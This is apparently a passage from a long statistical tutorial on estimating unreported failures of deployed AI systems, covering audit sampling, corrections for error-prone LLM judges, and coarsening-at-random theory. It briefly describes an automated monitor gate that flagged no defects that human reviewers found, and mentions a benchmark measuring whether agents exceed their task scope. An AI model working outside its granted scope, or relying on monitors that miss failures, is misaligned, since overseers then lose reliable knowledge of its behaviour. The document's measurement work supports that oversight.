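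Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true rate was known. They created 300,000 items, made about 0.5% of them violations, and sampled 10,000. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. When they made the scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

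Favoring high scores too strongly made the estimates less precise. With scores raised to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores. A few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

### Auditors who make mistakes

So far the auditors have judged every output correctly. Real ones have a sensitivity, Se, which is the share of failures that they flag, and a specificity, Sp, which is the share of good outputs that they pass. The flagged share a includes both real failures and false alarms:

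a = Se·q + (1 − Sp)·(1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose auditors flag 2.5% of silent outputs and their sensitivity is 0.8.

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 good outputs | Corrected failure rate q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 0.98 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 0.975 | 25 | 0% |

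Lowering specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the estimate by two-thirds, but lowering sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.7, with specificity at 0.99, raises it only from 1.9% to 2.2%. As with users' false reports, even a small false-alarm rate matters because good outputs greatly outnumber failures. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

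The investigator therefore needs a precise value for specificity to use the correction. If she tests her auditors on 200 good outputs, she should expect two false alarms at a specificity of 0.99 and four at 0.98, and these counts are too close to tell the two specificities apart. She needs about 2,500 good outputs to measure specificity to within 0.4 percentage points.

If the flagged share is smaller than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero when it corrects a language model's judgments of whether review comments are similar. Such a zero means that false alarms could account for all the flags, but there may still be failures.

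The correction is much more stable when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for its errors raised the estimated vulnerable share only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because misses and false alarms nearly canceled out.

An investigator can sometimes confine the Rogan-Gladen correction to a group where the event is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this to estimate how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mentioned that someone involved was pregnant. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of those. About 78% of the flagged reports did mention a pregnancy, so Rafe and Das could safely apply the correction to this group.

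For the other five million reports, Rafe and Das ran the model on a random sample of 499,306. It picked out 45. People read 42 of these and confirmed only 14. From this, Rafe and Das estimated that the keyword search had missed about 148 reports. Without the human check, the estimate would have been three times as high. Like the audit estimate, their total of 5,467 (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577) is the number of flagged cases plus the number of unflagged cases times the rate found in a sample of them.

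*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task, also adds the number of violations that a program can verify to a corrected estimate from a language model for the remaining cases. But it reports the uncorrected figure as its main result and the corrected one only as a sensitivity analysis.

### Correcting a language-model judge

A language model that labels outputs, often called a judge, makes large audits affordable. Dobi and colleagues say labeling with a language model costs Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review. The judge's errors would bias the estimate, but people can correct for them by labeling a small random sample of the outputs themselves.

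One way to use the human labels is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and apply Rogan-Gladen. Another, called prediction-powered inference, skips both quantities and subtracts the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's rate in the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate in the small sample).

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 silent outputs and flags 2.5% of them as failures. The judge and human reviewers both label another 3,000, where the judge flags 75 failures and the humans find 57. The judge overcounts by 18 in 3,000, or 0.6 percentage points, and subtracting that from 2.5% gives a corrected failure rate of 1.9%.

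This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the same errors occur in both samples and cancel on average. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ limits this loss by starting with the human rate and giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample).

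Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The investigator chooses the value that minimizes the variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For the example above, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, their formulas give these margins of error:

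| Method | 95% margin around 1.9% |
|---|---|
| 3,000 human labels alone | ±0.49 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.53 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.43 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.36 points |

Here Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse than ignoring the judge's labels. PPI++ does as well as about 5,600 human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

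They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Two language models predicted people's choices, and the researchers corrected these predictions with a random tenth of the human choices, 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, nearly useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But an ordinary interval from those human choices alone would be only about 23 to 26 points wide, so predictions this weak seem to have saved no human work.

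Other recent gains have been modest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when outputs were grouped by the judge's confidence. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels. The tradeoff is some bias if the true error rates lie outside the ranges.

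All of these corrections need human labels from the system being evaluated. When a company compares two versions of a model, measuring the judge's error rates on one and reusing them for the other can give the wrong result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that on biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from one model but only 1.09 for answers from another, where 1 is no better than guessing. In the paper's case study, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

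### A monitor that never flags anything

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case where no such correction is possible. The paper covers an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language-model judge scores the agent's test conversations, and an automatic gate marks each one as passed or failed. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Problems in the wider study included phantom items in the customer's cart and orders that the agent did not place after the customer confirmed them.

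With a flagged share of zero, the Rogan-Gladen numerator can't be positive, so the corrected failure rate can't be above zero. The gate reacts to technical breakdowns and a few fixed checks but doesn't use the judge's scores, so for quality defects its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1, and the formula becomes 0/0. The gate would have passed every conversation whether 1% or 90% of them had such defects.

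A lack of flags is informative only if someone has shown that the monitor can detect failures. If tests had shown that the monitor caught a fifth of failures, zero flags in 100 conversations would have put the flag rate below about 3% and therefore the failure rate below about 15%.

The judge flagged far more suspected bugs than the gate did. It wrote notes about them in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these concerned order confirmations or cart contents. The scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". No one checked the notes against the transcripts for accuracy.

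The paper's title refers to the share of known problems that the automated checks caught. In one batch, they caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues credit both catches to the gate, but the batch was the first 31 of 100 conversations, and the gate failed none of the 100. The catches more likely came from a log of the judge's low scores.

They also calculate the true failure rate for a gate that does flag conversations, assuming a sensitivity of about 20%. If the gate flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a specificity of 0.95. They present these numbers as rough illustrations, since they never measured specificity and their sensitivity refers to recurring problems, not individual conversations. Their test conversations also over-represented the kinds of problem the gate misses most.

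### Privacy, hidden harms and missed failures

Auditing unreported outputs means reading conversations that users never chose to show a reviewer. Defenders of audits can reply that a few thousand conversations are often enough and that a language model can do most of the reading. Pinterest uses its labels only to measure prevalence, never to act against a user. But Pinterest samples content that it already shows to other people, and chatbot conversations are usually more private.

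Reports can still identify people after automated redaction. Rafe and Das received reports with names and telephone numbers already replaced, and ran a second program to remove other identifiers. Of 58 reports that described harm to a fetus, 25 still contained a name, address or other identifier. Rafe and Das therefore limited access to named readers under a data agreement.

A company could let users opt out of audits, but then it wouldn't know how often their unreported outputs failed. If 10% of unreported outputs came from these users and 2% of the rest failed, the failure rate among all unreported outputs could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The audit would still be far more informative than voluntary reports, but the company would need an assumption about the users who opted out to narrow this range.

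Some harms don't appear in the transcript. A reviewer would pass medical advice that is sound for most people, even if it is dangerous for a user who never mentioned her condition. The crash reports had the same problem, because reading them more carefully could not reveal pregnancies that officers never wrote down. By comparing the reports with birth statistics, Rafe and Das estimated that they recorded at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers one would expect to find in crashes.

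The investigator can define failure as something a reviewer can check, such as a false statement or an omitted warning. Her estimate then covers bad outputs, not injuries. To learn about injuries, she has to go beyond the transcript, for example by contacting a random sample of users. Some won't answer, so she will again have missing reports, though on a smaller scale.

Auditors also miss failures that are visible. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the company had used only one of them, it would have estimated a failure rate of 19% or 11%, depending on which one it chose. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer, but combining reviewers doesn't help with failures that all of them tend to miss.

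Even so, what auditors miss is easier to estimate than what users don't report. The investigator can measure how many failures auditors catch by planting some in the outputs they review, without showing them to users. Auditors also look at every output they receive, so they are likely to catch a much larger share of failures than the 1.5% that users reported in the running example. If they catch between 60% and 100% of failures and raise no false alarms, the 60 failures they found among 3,000 unreported outputs imply a true failure rate between 2.0% and 3.3%.

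## Which reporting processes are coarsened at random

A random audit satisfies coarsening at random (CAR) by design. Ordinary feedback isn't designed to satisfy CAR, so an investigator who assumes that it does needs some other reason to believe that silence is equally likely after failures and good outputs. Several statisticians and computer scientists have worked out exactly which processes satisfy CAR, and few of those processes resemble spontaneous complaints.

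### The three prisoners

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, use an old puzzle to show how hard CAR can be to satisfy. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". The survivor must then be a or c. If prisoner a conditions on this fact alone, his chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had said "c", so he could have reached the same conclusion without asking.

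The correct answer depends on what the jailer does when a is the survivor, because only then does he have a choice. Let g be the probability that he names b in that case. If c is the survivor, he has to name b. So

P(a survives, given "b") = (1/3 × g)/(1/3 × g + 1/3 × 1) = g/(1 + g).

If the jailer tosses a fair coin, g is 1/2 and the prisoner's chance of survival after hearing "b" is still 1/3. It is 1/2 only if g is 1, so that the jailer names b whenever he can. But then he says "c" only when b is the survivor, so a prisoner who hears "c" is certain to die, although simple conditioning still gives him a chance of 1/2. No rule the jailer could follow makes simple conditioning correct for both "b" and "c". The same is true of the Monty Hall host, who must avoid both the contestant's door and the prize.

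Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if a process has only two possible observations and they overlap, CAR requires the true value to lie in the overlap either always or never. With complaints alone, the two possible observations are {fail} and {fail, good}, which overlap at {fail}. This is why complaints alone satisfy CAR only if every output fails.

In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", tossing a coin to choose if the result is 3 or 4. After the announcement "1 to 4", 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/3, and 3 and 4 each have 1/6, because half of the 3s and 4s lead to the other announcement. A listener might mistakenly give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

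Coarsening at random (CAR) is guaranteed regardless of the probabilities only when the possible observations never overlap, as with age brackets. AI feedback has no such guarantee, because silence is compatible with every verdict a user could have reported and so overlaps with all of them.

### Which patterns of observation allow CAR

Jaeger calls his first approach to the question a static analysis. The investigator lists the observations that could follow each possible true value. She doesn't need to know how likely they are.

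| Process | True value | Possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided reports | Fail | Failure verdict, silence |
| | Good | Good verdict, silence |
| One-sided reports | Fail | Failure verdict, silence |
| | Good | Silence |
| Three prisoners | a survives | "b", "c" |
| | b survives | "c" |
| | c survives | "b" |

Under CAR, an observation has the same probability for every true value compatible with it. CAR is therefore possible exactly when the investigator can assign each observation a single positive number so that, for every true value, the numbers for the observations compatible with it add up to one. Two-sided reports allow this, for example with 0.003 for each verdict and 0.997 for silence.

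One-sided reports cannot be coarsened at random. Silence is the only item on the list for good outputs, so it has probability one for them. Coarsening at random would require silence to have the same probability for failures, which leaves no probability for failure verdicts. Jaeger shows that the same conflict arises whenever one list contains everything on another list and something more. It arises in the three prisoners problem because the list for a contains everything on each of the other two lists.

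CAR can be impossible even without such nesting. Suppose six observations form a grid with two rows and three columns, and there are five true values, one for each row and each column. Each true value can lead only to the observations in its own row or column. No true value's list of possible observations contains another's, but CAR would require the probabilities in every row and every column to add up to 1. The grid would then add up to 2 by rows and 3 by columns, which is a contradiction. Jaeger proves that if adding up lists in this way produces no contradiction, some reporting mechanism satisfies CAR, whatever the shares of the true values.

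This analysis can rule out CAR but can't show that it holds. Two-sided reports pass it even if users are a hundred times as likely to comment on failures as on good outputs. To judge whether CAR holds, the investigator has to consider how the reports come about.

### Coarsening completely at random

Jaeger's second approach, a procedural analysis, asks which step-by-step processes produce CAR. The simplest has two steps:

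1. Choose a way of dividing the possible values into groups that don't overlap. The choice can be random but must not depend on the true value.
2. Report the group that contains the true value.

Data from such a process are coarsened completely at random. Grünwald and Halpern compare the first step to an investigator choosing which sensor to read without controlling what it shows.

If an output can only be a failure or good, there are two ways to divide the possible outcomes. Separating {fail} from {good} amounts to a full check, and leaving {fail, good} together amounts to no check. If the process chooses the full check with probability v, failures and good outputs both receive a verdict with probability v.

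Data can meet this definition even when the gaps depend on the results. In the earlier example, doctors give a second test only after a positive first one, so the first result alone determines the gaps. The data are still coarsened completely at random in Jaeger's sense, because the doctors always divide the possible results into the same three groups: negative on the first test, positive then negative, and positive on both.

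With three categories, CAR can hold without this stronger condition. *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random* (Gill and Grünwald, 2008) discusses an example that can be applied to a strange but possible reviewer. Each output is good, slightly wrong or badly wrong. The reviewer knows which, tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two categories that don't apply, and reports only that the output is not in that category. Suppose 70% of outputs are good, 20% slightly wrong and 10% badly wrong.

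| True category | "Not badly wrong" | "Not good" | "Not slightly wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (70%) | 35% | | 35% |
| Slightly wrong (20%) | 10% | 10% | |
| Badly wrong (10%) | | 5% | 5% |
| All outputs | 45% | 15% | 40% |

Each remark has a probability of 1/2 under both of the categories it allows, so CAR holds. The investigator can recover the true shares from the bottom row. The reviewer says "not badly wrong" for half of the outputs that aren't badly wrong, so doubling that remark's share gives the 90% of outputs that aren't badly wrong, and the other 10% are. But dividing the categories into separate groups could not produce these remarks, because any two remarks overlap.

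The result depends on the coin being fair. If the reviewer instead rules out the more serious of the two false categories 55% of the time, he labels 49.5% of outputs "not badly wrong", and the same calculation puts the badly wrong share at 1% instead of 10%.

### Robust processes and fair coins

Jaeger calls a process robust if it still satisfies CAR after the probabilities of its random steps change, as long as nothing possible becomes impossible or the reverse. He proves that robust processes produce only data that are coarsened completely at random.

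Suppose the reviewer tosses a coin and rules out the more serious of the two false categories on heads and the less serious one on tails. He then says "not slightly wrong" about a good output on tails, but about a badly wrong output on heads, so CAR holds only if the coin is exactly fair. A robust process can't rely on such a balance, so for any given result of the coin tosses, it must make the same report for every true value that the report allows. Each result then divides the values into separate groups, which is coarsening completely at random.

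Jaeger also considers what he calls honest processes, which use no more information about the true value than they reveal. They produce exactly the same data as the robust ones. The reviewer is not honest in this sense, because he has to know the exact category to say what it isn't. Jaeger concludes that investigators who assume CAR without the stronger condition are usually assuming a delicate balance they have no reason to expect.

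Gill and Grünwald disagree with his notion of robustness. They describe all CAR mechanisms using uniform multicovers. A uniform multicover is a collection of sets in which every true value belongs to the same number of sets, k. An ordinary division into separate groups has k = 1. The reviewer's three remarks have k = 2, since each category is compatible with two of them. To generate data, the process does the following:

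1. Choose one multicover from a fixed list, with any probabilities, without regard to the true value.
2. Find the k sets in it that contain the true value.
3. Report one of them, each with probability 1/k.

Gill and Grünwald prove that this procedure always satisfies CAR and that every CAR mechanism is an example of it. They argue that it needs no fine-tuning, because equal probabilities are easy to obtain. Coins and dice, for example, are normally fair without anyone having to adjust a biased version. Jaeger instead treats a fair coin as one of many settings a real process might have.

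In practice the two sides nearly agree. Some CAR mechanisms need a very large k. When the number of categories n is odd, k can reach at least the nth Fibonacci number, which is 2 for three categories, 34 for nine and 10,946 for 21. Gill and Grünwald doubt that nature produces processes with such large k. They think small values of k above 1 may sometimes be realistic, but that CAR without complete randomness will be very rare.

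The disagreement doesn't affect the estimation of unreported failures from verdicts and silence. When there are only two true values and both occur, CAR means that the reporting probabilities r and s are equal, so the coarsening is always completely at random. The same is true within groups if the company records features of every output, because each group can have its own v. An investigator can therefore ask whether the chance of a verdict in any reporting process depends on whether the output failed.

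### Four reporting processes

| Process | Does CAR hold overall? | Does it hold given recorded features? |
|---|---|---|
| A user complains when upset | No | Not for complaints alone |
| A monitor flags outputs above a score, and staff review them | No | Yes, but with no information below the threshold |
| A random prompt that users must answer | Yes | Yes |
| A random prompt that users may skip | Only if failure doesn't affect skipping | Yes, if skipping depends only on those features |

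If a user only complains when upset, her reports fail the static analysis. If she also praises outputs she likes, CAR becomes possible, but only if she comments on failures at exactly the same rate as on good outputs. Equal rates would be a coincidence, and a small change to the feedback buttons could make them unequal.

Vague complaints are also a problem because a user is more likely to say "something is off" about a badly wrong output than about a slightly wrong one. *Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts* (2026), a paper on gene-sequencing data, shows that coarsening at random (CAR) typically fails when the chance of a vague report depends on how well the report fits the true value.

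Sorting conversations by topic may not help much. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, call CAR within each topic a strong assumption. They tested several models on a public data set, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality and simulating users whose feedback depended on both topic and satisfaction. Without prior information about response rates, every model that used topics missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. With that information, their best model missed by 4 to 13 points.

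Morandi and Viswanathan take this prior information from how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. But those counts fit many failure rates equally well, as in the running example, so the better estimates depend on the operator's beliefs about who responds.

**A monitor that flags outputs above a score.** Suppose a monitor scores a million outputs, and staff review the 20,000 with the highest scores and find 6,000 failures. Coarsening at random (CAR) fails overall because the monitor selected the outputs most likely to be failures, so the 30% failure rate among reviewed outputs should not be applied to the rest.

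Coarsening at random holds once the investigator takes the score into account. Every output above the threshold gets a verdict, whether or not it failed, and no output below it does. The process has the same form as the doctors' two tests. But the failure rate among the 980,000 outputs below the threshold could be anything, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98.6%.

CAR isn't enough here because the process violates a second condition, positivity. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that positivity requires every kind of case to have some chance of complete observation. The company can meet this condition by also reviewing a small random sample of outputs below the threshold. If it reviews nothing and counts every flag as a failure, its reports are one-sided and CAR fails, even if every flag is correct.

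**Random prompts that users must answer are coarsened at random (CAR).** The system asks "Was this response correct?" after a random 1% of outputs, and users can't continue until they answer. The computer's random choice is the coin toss that CAR requires. The process is also robust, because the company can raise the rate to 5%, or prompt coding users more often and adjust for it, without making whether an answer is missing depend on whether the output failed.

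If users report a failure in 200 of 10,000 answers to the prompt, the estimated failure rate is 2%. But CAR doesn't guarantee that the answers are accurate. A user in a hurry may click anything, and one who hasn't noticed a mistake will say the response was correct. If users recognize only 40% of failures and never report a good output as a failure, the true rate is 5%. The prompt measures how often users notice failures, so it works better for obvious failures than for subtle ones.

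**The same prompt when users may skip it.** Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 users answer, 300 of whom report a failure, and the other 4,000 skip the question. The failure rate among answers is 5%. Even if every answer is right, the rate among all prompted outputs could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the skipped outputs were failures. This range is far narrower than the one for spontaneous feedback, but still too wide for most purposes.

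The computer chose at random which outputs to ask about, but users chose whether to answer. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same problem in drug trials, where some patients drop out before the final measurement. In one real study they mention, physicians judged that the drug affected dropouts very differently from the patients who stayed. Similarly, a user who receives a useless answer may be eager to report it, or may close the window without answering.

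CAR holds among prompted outputs if skipping depends only on features the company records, such as whether the user is on a phone. The company also has to record which outputs it asked about. Otherwise it can't tell a skipped question from one it never asked, and the range goes back to nearly 0% to 100%. A supposedly mandatory prompt also belongs in this category if many users quit instead of answering.

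### Evidence about a particular deployment

Mathur and colleagues use what is known about causes to decide whether data are missing at random. The investigator draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. When failure is the only variable with missing values, and barring exact cancellations, the data are missing at random if and only if the recorded features block every path in the diagram between failure and the presence of a verdict.

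Two paths are likely in AI feedback:

- Difficult tasks may cause more failures and also attract users who comment more. Recording the kind of task can block this path.
- A failure may annoy the user, who then comments. Recording the kind of task doesn't block this path. The company would have to measure annoyance for every output, including the silent ones.

It therefore helps to find out who or what decides whether an output gets a verdict, and when. A failure can't influence the decision if a random number generator makes it before the system responds, but it probably can if the user decides after reading the response. The company's code and logs can show how it chose which outputs to ask users about, how many people answered, and which features it recorded for everyone.

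Mathur and colleagues warn that recording more features can also do harm. Suppose 10% of outputs fail, and half of all users are talkative. Talkative users comment on 1% of outputs and quiet users on 0.1%, regardless of failure. CAR then holds, and the failure rate among the verdicts is the correct 10%. Now suppose the company adjusts for whether the user contacted support, which talkative users always do and quiet users do only after a failure. Among users who contacted support, all of the good outputs but only half of the failures went to talkative users. Good outputs in this group are therefore more likely than failures to have a verdict, and the adjusted estimate falls to 6%.

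Mathur and colleagues recommend adjusting for recorded features that help cause either the outcome or the gaps in the data, and leaving out those that are only correlated with them. Contacting support is a consequence of failure and talkativeness, so it should be left out. In their study of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, they excluded income for this reason. Including it had made the estimated effects look smaller.

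An experiment can provide evidence against CAR. In the earlier example of randomized reminders, failures made up 10% of verdicts without a reminder and 6.2% with one. If CAR had held in both halves, the two shares would have been equal, apart from chance. Equal shares would not have proved CAR, though, because the reminder might have increased r and s by the same factor.

The most direct test of CAR is to check a random sample of the outputs whose users skipped the prompt. Suppose reviewers examine 400 of 4,000 such outputs. If about 20 failed, the rate matches the 5% among answers, and CAR is a reasonable approximation. If 60 failed, users skipped the prompt more often after failures, and the overall failure rate is about 9%.

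## Why the data alone cannot refute coarsening at random

If an investigator's model of the outputs is saturated, meaning that it allows every distribution of true values, some CAR model will fit any set of counts exactly. She therefore cannot reject CAR because of a poor fit to the reports she already has, though she may prefer such a test to the work of checking silent outputs.

Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, proved that for any finite number of categories, a saturated model combined with an unspecified coarsening at random (CAR) mechanism puts no restriction on the distribution of the observations.

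### Any counts will fit

With only verdicts and silence, the match is easy to find. Suppose users report F outputs as failures and G as good, out of N. Set the probability of a verdict and the failure rate at

v = (F + G)/N and p = F/(F + G).

The model then predicts N·v·p = F failure verdicts, N·v·(1 − p) = G good verdicts, and no verdict for the rest. In the running data, v is 0.3% and p is 10%. If users had instead reported 2,700 failures and 300 good outputs, p would be 90%, and the fit would still be exact. Unusual counts change the estimated failure rate but are never evidence against CAR.

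A CAR model's match to the data is harder to see when observations overlap. The tutorial *Learning and Reasoning With Incomplete Data* (Jaeger, 2010) gives an example with categories 1 to 4 and 13 observations: {1, 2} six times, {1, 4} three times, {2, 3} three times and {3} once. A CAR model in which categories 1 to 4 have shares of 7/14, 5/14, 2/14 and 0 reproduces these frequencies exactly.

### The compatibility condition

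To check a match like this, we can use Jaeger's condition for weak CAR, which earlier showed that complaints alone leave no room for good outputs. Write m(U) for the share of observations that are the set U, and P(U) for the probability that the true value lies in U. A distribution of true values can reproduce the observed frequencies under weak CAR if and only if, for every value w with positive probability,

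Σ m(U)/P(U) = 1, over all observed sets U that contain w.

As before, each quotient m(U)/P(U) is the probability of observing U, given a true value in U.

In the tutorial's example, the set {1, 2} has probability 12/14 and {1, 4} has probability 7/14. For category 1 the sum is therefore

(6/13)/(12/14) + (3/13)/(7/14) = 7/13 + 6/13 = 1.

Categories 2 and 3 also have a sum of 1, and category 4 has zero probability, so the condition doesn't apply to it.

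In the running data, only a failure rate of 10% satisfies the condition. With a failure rate of 2.2%, for example, CAR would require the chances of a verdict and of silence to add up to about 101.1% for failures, so that rate fits the data only if the mechanism violates CAR.

### Why a match always exists

Jaeger's Theorem 4.4 connects this condition to the likelihoods. It concerns the saturated model under weak CAR, and proves that the following statements about a distribution of true values are equivalent:

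- Some weak-CAR mechanism combines with it to reproduce the observed frequencies exactly.
- It maximizes the weak-CAR likelihood over all distributions.
- Its face-value likelihood is positive, and is a local maximum among distributions that give positive probability to the same categories.

The first statement implies the second because no model can have a higher likelihood than one that reproduces the observed frequencies. The second implies the third because the mechanism's part of the weak-CAR likelihood depends only on which categories have positive probability. Among distributions that give positive probability to the same categories, the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor.

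To get from the third statement back to the first, take the logarithm of the face-value likelihood and divide by the number of observations:

ℓ = Σ m(U) × log P(U).

If we increase the probability of category w slightly, ℓ rises at the rate

S(w) = Σ m(U)/P(U), over all observed sets U that contain w,

which is exactly the sum in the compatibility condition. At a maximum, S(w) must be the same for every category with positive probability. Otherwise we could raise the likelihood by moving a little probability from a category with a lower sum to one with a higher sum. The average of these sums, weighted by the categories' probabilities, is always

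Σ P(w) × S(w) = Σ [m(U)/P(U)] × P(U) = Σ m(U) = 1.

Since the sums are all equal and average 1, each of them is 1. The distribution therefore satisfies the compatibility condition.

Theorem 4.9 uses this to show that a match always exists. Consider any group of categories that includes at least one member of every observed set. Some distribution restricted to that group maximizes the face-value likelihood, and it satisfies the condition. The group of all categories always qualifies, which guarantees a match. Smaller groups may also qualify, and they can give different answers.

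In the three prisoners puzzle, CAR was impossible because each prisoner had a chance of surviving, but a saturated model doesn't require this. If the jailer names b and c equally often over many repetitions, a CAR model in which a always survives fits his answers exactly. Prisoner a can reject this model because he knows the odds, but the jailer's answers alone don't contradict it.

Theorem 4.7 gives the corresponding result for strong CAR, that a distribution matches the data if and only if it maximizes the face-value likelihood over *all* distributions. At such a maximum, S(w) is at most 1 for a category w with zero probability, because otherwise giving w a little probability would raise the likelihood. If S(w) is below 1, the mechanism can assign the rest to the observation {w}, which never occurs because w never does. Jaeger credits the difficult part of this proof to Gill and colleagues,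 who also showed that the strong-CAR match is essentially unique, in that any two matches give every observed set the same probability.

When there are infinitely many possible values, the data alone can refute coarsening at random. Cator (2004) shows this in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* for medical data that record only when a patient saw a doctor and whether a disease had begun by then. Cator also points out that the result for finitely many values requires every non-empty set of values to be a possible observation.

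This requirement matters for feedback forms. Suppose there are 300 complaints, no favorable reports and 999,700 silences. Strong CAR can fit these counts if every output failed and a good output, had there been one, would have drawn a good verdict with probability 0.0003. That is possible only if the form has a thumbs-up button. Weak CAR fits with or without the button, and an investigator can reject it only if she knows that at least one output was good.

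### When CAR allows more than one answer

In Jaeger's example with three observations, weak CAR has two best solutions and strong CAR has only one. The observations are again "nothing terrible" (good or slightly wrong), "something is off" (slightly or badly wrong) and silence. Jaeger adds a third explanation to the two compared earlier. In it, each category has a share of one-third.

| Shares of good, slightly wrong and badly wrong | S(good) | S(slightly wrong) | S(badly wrong) |
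|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

The first two distributions satisfy the weak CAR condition because every category with positive probability has a sum of 1. The equal shares do not satisfy it. Theorem 4.9 also leads to the first two distributions. "Slightly wrong" is compatible with all three observations, so that category is enough by itself. Without it, the investigator needs both other categories.

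The second distribution fails strong CAR because the sum for "slightly wrong" is 5/3, which is above 1. It maximizes the face-value likelihood only among distributions that give "slightly wrong" zero probability, and giving that category some probability would raise the likelihood. The first distribution satisfies strong CAR because the sums for its two unused categories are below 1.

The likelihoods agree with these checks:

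| Shares of good, slightly wrong and badly wrong | Face-value likelihood | Weak CAR | Strong CAR | Any mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 1/108 | 1/27 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/9 | 4/243 | 4/243 | 1/27 |

The likelihood is highest, at 1/27, when a model gives each of the three observations a probability of 1/3. Without CAR, equal shares of good, slightly wrong and badly wrong outputs can also reach this maximum. For example, users might always say "nothing terrible" about good outputs and "something is off" about badly wrong ones, and never comment on slightly wrong ones. This mechanism strongly violates CAR but fits the observations as well as the best CAR model.

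The tie under weak CAR can also affect software. The EM algorithm, a standard method for incomplete data, fills in each incomplete observation according to the current estimate, re-estimates the shares from the completed data, and repeats. In a saturated model, each round multiplies a category's probability by its S(w). If the algorithm starts from equal shares, the estimate for "slightly wrong" rises from 1/3 to 4/9 in the first round and eventually approaches 1. If it starts from half good and half badly wrong, the estimate never changes, because the sums for those two categories are already 1 and multiplying zero by 5/3 leaves "slightly wrong" at zero. Jaeger notes that the estimates the algorithm leaves unchanged are exactly the weak-CAR matches.

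### Models that violate CAR fit equally well

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows that any fitted model that violates MAR has a counterpart that satisfies MAR and fits the observed data equally well. The counterpart keeps the original model's predictions for the observed data and replaces its predictions for the missing values with those that MAR implies. The fit doesn't change, because the likelihood depends only on what was observed. Investigators often compare the fit of a model that assumes MAR with that of one that doesn't to infer why data are missing, but the result depends on the particular models they chose.

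For tables of categories, they show that a saturated MAR model has exactly as many free parameters as the table has free cells. For the running data, that model is the CAR model with a failure rate of 10%. It fits no better than a model in which failures are five times as likely as good outputs to draw a verdict:

| | Reporting ratio 1 (CAR) | Reporting ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 2.2% |
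| Chance that a failure draws a verdict | 0.30% | 1.38% |
| Chance that a good output draws a verdict | 0.30% | 0.276% |
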